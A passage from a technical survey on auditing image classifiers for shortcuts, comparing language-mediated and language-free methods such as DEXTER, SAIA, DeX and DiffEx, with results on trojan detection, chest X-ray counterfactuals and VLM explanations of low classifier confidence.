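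These trials don't measure false alarms, because every trojan was real. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be strongly learned and may be much easier to find than real faults. All the secret triggers had common names, which suited TextCAVs. Neither trial included B2T, LADDER, DEXTER, SAIA or counterfactual alignment, so there are no hit rates for those methods on a shared set of flaws.

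### Choosing between them

The table draws on these trials and the experiments in earlier sections. Its rows describe tendencies, and individual methods differ a lot.

| | Language-mediated audit | Language-free audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it can find | Objects, settings and arrangements that captions or word lists cover | Features that a generator can draw or that separate groups of images, with or without a name |
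| What it misses | Blur, grain, slight colour casts and anything nobody proposes | Features that the generator can't draw, that the grouping splits up or that viewers don't notice |
| Likely false alarms | Invented objects, and familiar words for things that only accompany the real feature | Unintended changes by the generator, groups that reflect the photographs, and comparison classifiers that detect the wrong thing |
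| Access | Labels or scores for B2T and SAIA; weights for DEXTER | Usually gradients or activations, plus suitable images |
| Cost | Mostly computing, such as about $3 for ten rounds of SAIA | Computing and people's time, such as about 24 hours for one dermatologist to read 960 pairs |
| Who can check the result | Anyone can read it, but a check needs new images and the classifier | Anyone who knows the subject can inspect the images, but a name for the feature still needs a test |

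The choice of audit often depends on the auditor's access to the classifier. An auditor who can only send images and receive scores can run SAIA but can't calculate the gradients that counterfactual alignment needs. With full access, computing time matters more. DEXTER's search takes about ten minutes per class, so searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take about a week. Generating 100 images and writing the report adds only about 15 seconds per class.

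Readable output can also look more reliable than it is. Carnemolla and colleagues scored the images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with CLIP-IQA, which measures whether a picture is closer in CLIP's space to "Good photo" or "Bad photo". DEXTER scored 0.94 and DiffExplainer 0.89. DEXTER's pictures probably look more like ordinary photographs because its prompts consist of real words. But if a classifier responds to an odd texture, an accurate picture of that texture might score badly. DEXTER's user study favoured DiffExplainer for matches of that kind.

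Language-free measures such as relative change also need words to interpret them, so the practical question is when the words should come in.

### Images first, words last

One option is to find the evidence without text, keep the images, and then ask an expert to describe them, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their dermatologists. Another expert can use the images to correct a poor description.

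The instructions given to experts affect what they can find. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) used an image generator to find the directions that most affected a chest X-ray classifier. Radiologists listed the common signs of three diseases, then checked whether those signs appeared when the generator moved ten healthy X-rays along the three most important directions. This method can confirm that a classifier responds to medically relevant features. But a list of disease signs doesn't include hospital tags or changes in exposure, so a radiologist who follows it closely could overlook a visible shortcut. Free-text answers, like the dermatologists' first ones, avoid this problem.

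It is also unclear how much counterfactual images help doctors in practice. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, once with heat maps or similar explanations and once with an animated counterfactual. These ratings measure trust in a prediction, which a doctor can have without identifying what the classifier used. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes counterfactuals from the classifier alone and leaves to future work whether clinicians find them useful for audits.

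FEUD, one of the entries in the trojan competition, combines images and text automatically. It first searches for a patch that triggers the wrong label. CLIP then describes the patch, and a diffusion model uses both the patch and the description to draw a clearer version. Its pictures were the most realistic in the competition. However, a wrong description can change the final picture, and a viewer who sees only that picture can't tell. The original patch is better evidence, even if it is harder to recognise, so an auditor should keep it.

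### Showing a language model both versions

A VLM can also describe the difference between an image and its counterfactual. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) tested whether including the counterfactual helps a VLM explain why a classifier lacked confidence in its prediction. This is a different question from why the classifier chose a label.

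The researchers' confidence measure multiplies the classifier's highest class probability by an estimate of how likely the image is to belong to the same distribution as the training data. If the classifier gives "crater" a probability of 0.95 but the estimate is only 0.2 (invented numbers), the product is 0.19. The researchers collected 600 low-scoring images of a simulated lunar landscape and 600 of German speed-limit signs, each with one of six known problems. They made most of the images by altering normal ones, for example by adding noise or raising the brightness. The "unfamiliar content" images showed things the classifier had not seen in training, such as astronauts or a 20 km/h sign.

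The 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 received either the low-scoring image alone or that image with a high-scoring counterfactual. The researchers judged whether each of its explanations named the right problem. They tried three ways of making the counterfactual, so the table gives a range for that condition.

| Problem | Lunar, image alone | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, image alone | Signs, with counterfactual |
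|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 18.8% | 34.7–37.2% | 19.0% | 29.2–30.8% |

The counterfactual clearly helped, but noise alone accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain on the lunar images and more than four-fifths on the signs. Without the counterfactual, Llama did well only on pixelation, and it may have been doing little more than always answering "pixelation", which would average 16.7%. Even with two images to compare, Llama almost never noticed the unfamiliar speed limit. This matters for audits because an unexpected object or symbol is a more typical shortcut than noise.

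The improvement also doesn't show that the explanations reflect the classifier. One of the three methods changes the image until the confidence measure is high enough. The other two make the counterfactual without using the classifier, one by passing the image through an autoencoder and the other by reconstructing the most similar image from a set of ordinary ones. All three helped about equally, so Llama may have benefited mainly from seeing a normal image for comparison.

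Pohland and Tomlin report that Llama often invented details and sometimes reversed the explanation, especially when given two images. Fine-tuning on a few thousand images with correct explanations raised the average to 96–100%, with or without counterfactuals. But this training covered the same six problems, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

### Edits that begin with a word

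Other methods choose the words first and use them to make the edits. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025), the target classifier decides whether a photograph is private or public. Their method, DeX, does the following:

1. A VLM describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags, such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment".
2. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags. Ten tags would give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 combinations.
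3. For each combination, it subtracts the text vector of a neutral phrase from the text vector of a phrase with the tags, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction e.
4. It subtracts the direction from the photograph's vector x and runs the classifier on the result:

edited vector = x − e

5. If the label changes from private to public, the combination is a possible explanation. DeX selects up to three that balance a confident new label against similarity to the original and that differ from one another.

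DeX doesn't generate images, so it avoids the computation and errors of an image generator. The classifier's response to the edited vector is also better evidence than a caption. But DeX works only if subtracting a word's vector removes that word's meaning from the image and nothing else. Baia and Cavallaro found that removing "baby" also lowered the similarity to "one year old", as it should, and left the similarity to unrelated concepts mostly unchanged. In a text-only check, they compared the vector for two concepts written together with the sum of their separate vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.61, so the arithmetic is only approximate.

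The edit can also be large. If x has length 1 and is at right angles to e, the edited vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 to the original. With up to 175 attempts per photograph, a few labels might change only because the edited vector has moved away from the vectors of real images. Subtracting random phrases would show how often this happens. When Yamauchi and colleagues moved a classifier's activations towards random phrases, the class score fell in most cases.

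A further limit applies if the classifier is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. With weights w, the score changes by −(w · e), which is the same for every photograph. The tag "licence" would change the score by the same amount for a picture of a driving licence as for a picture of a beach. The photograph affects only which tags DeX tries and how far the score must move to change the label.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) does generate the edited images. Its method, DiffEx, uses a VLM to write a tree of attributes for a subject such as faces. A diffusion-based editor applies each broad attribute to a set of photographs, and the classifier scores the results. DiffEx keeps the attributes with the highest average scores, then tries more specific versions of them and keeps only those that score higher than their parent. On an age classifier, this led from "beard"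 to particular kinds of beard.

The tree saves a lot of computation, but a broad edit is sometimes too vague to guide the search well. If changing "mouth features" hardly affects the score, the search may never try a goatee. The search also looks for attributes that raise a score, so an auditor would have to run it again for the opposite label to find attributes that lower the score.

StylEx, the method Lang and colleagues used, finds visual changes first and leaves people to name them. DiffEx starts with names that a VLM lists, then edits images to test them. Unlike StylEx, it doesn't need a new generator for each classifier or experts to label the results, and Kazimi and colleagues report that it found more attributes, including "macular hole" in images of the retina. But it can test only attributes that the VLM lists and the editor can draw. An ophthalmologist would have to confirm that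 the edited images show macular holes before anyone relied on the name.

### Comparing two radiology reports

For X-rays, an auditor could replace the general VLM with a report generator, a model that writes a radiology report from an image. The auditor would compare its report on the original image with its report on the target classifier's counterfactual. No published study appears to do this to audit a separate classifier, though one may exist. The closest work uses counterfactuals for the report generators themselves.

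In *Cyclic Vision-Language Manipulator*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied which features of an X-ray led a report generator to report a finding. They reduced each generated report to a list from 13 categories, such as "pneumonia" and "support devices", and trained a diffusion model to redraw the X-ray from that list. To test one finding, they removed it from the list, drew a new X-ray and ran the report generator again. If the new report no longer included the finding, the difference between the two X-rays showed what might have led the generator to report it.

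Across 569 findings in 400 images, this succeeded 71.2% of the time for the report generator R2Gen and 69.0% for another, R2GenCMN. A diffusion model trained on human-written reports instead of the generator's own did almost as well, with 70.3% and 65.5%. Many of the edits may therefore remove the usual signs of a disease rather than anything specific to one report generator.

*Contrastive Learning with Counterfactual Explanations for Radiology Report Generation* (2024) instead uses counterfactuals during training to help a report generator avoid spurious features.

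If someone applied a report generator to a classifier audit, the results would depend on what radiology reports normally mention. Kumar and colleagues studied two shortcuts, a pacemaker and a black dot in the centre of the X-ray. If the counterfactual removed the pacemaker, the report on the counterfactual image might no longer mention support devices, which would give the auditor a useful lead. If it removed the dot, the reports on the two images could be identical, because radiologists have no reason to describe such a dot and the generator learned from their reports. Someone who looked at the two X-rays side by side would see the difference immediately.
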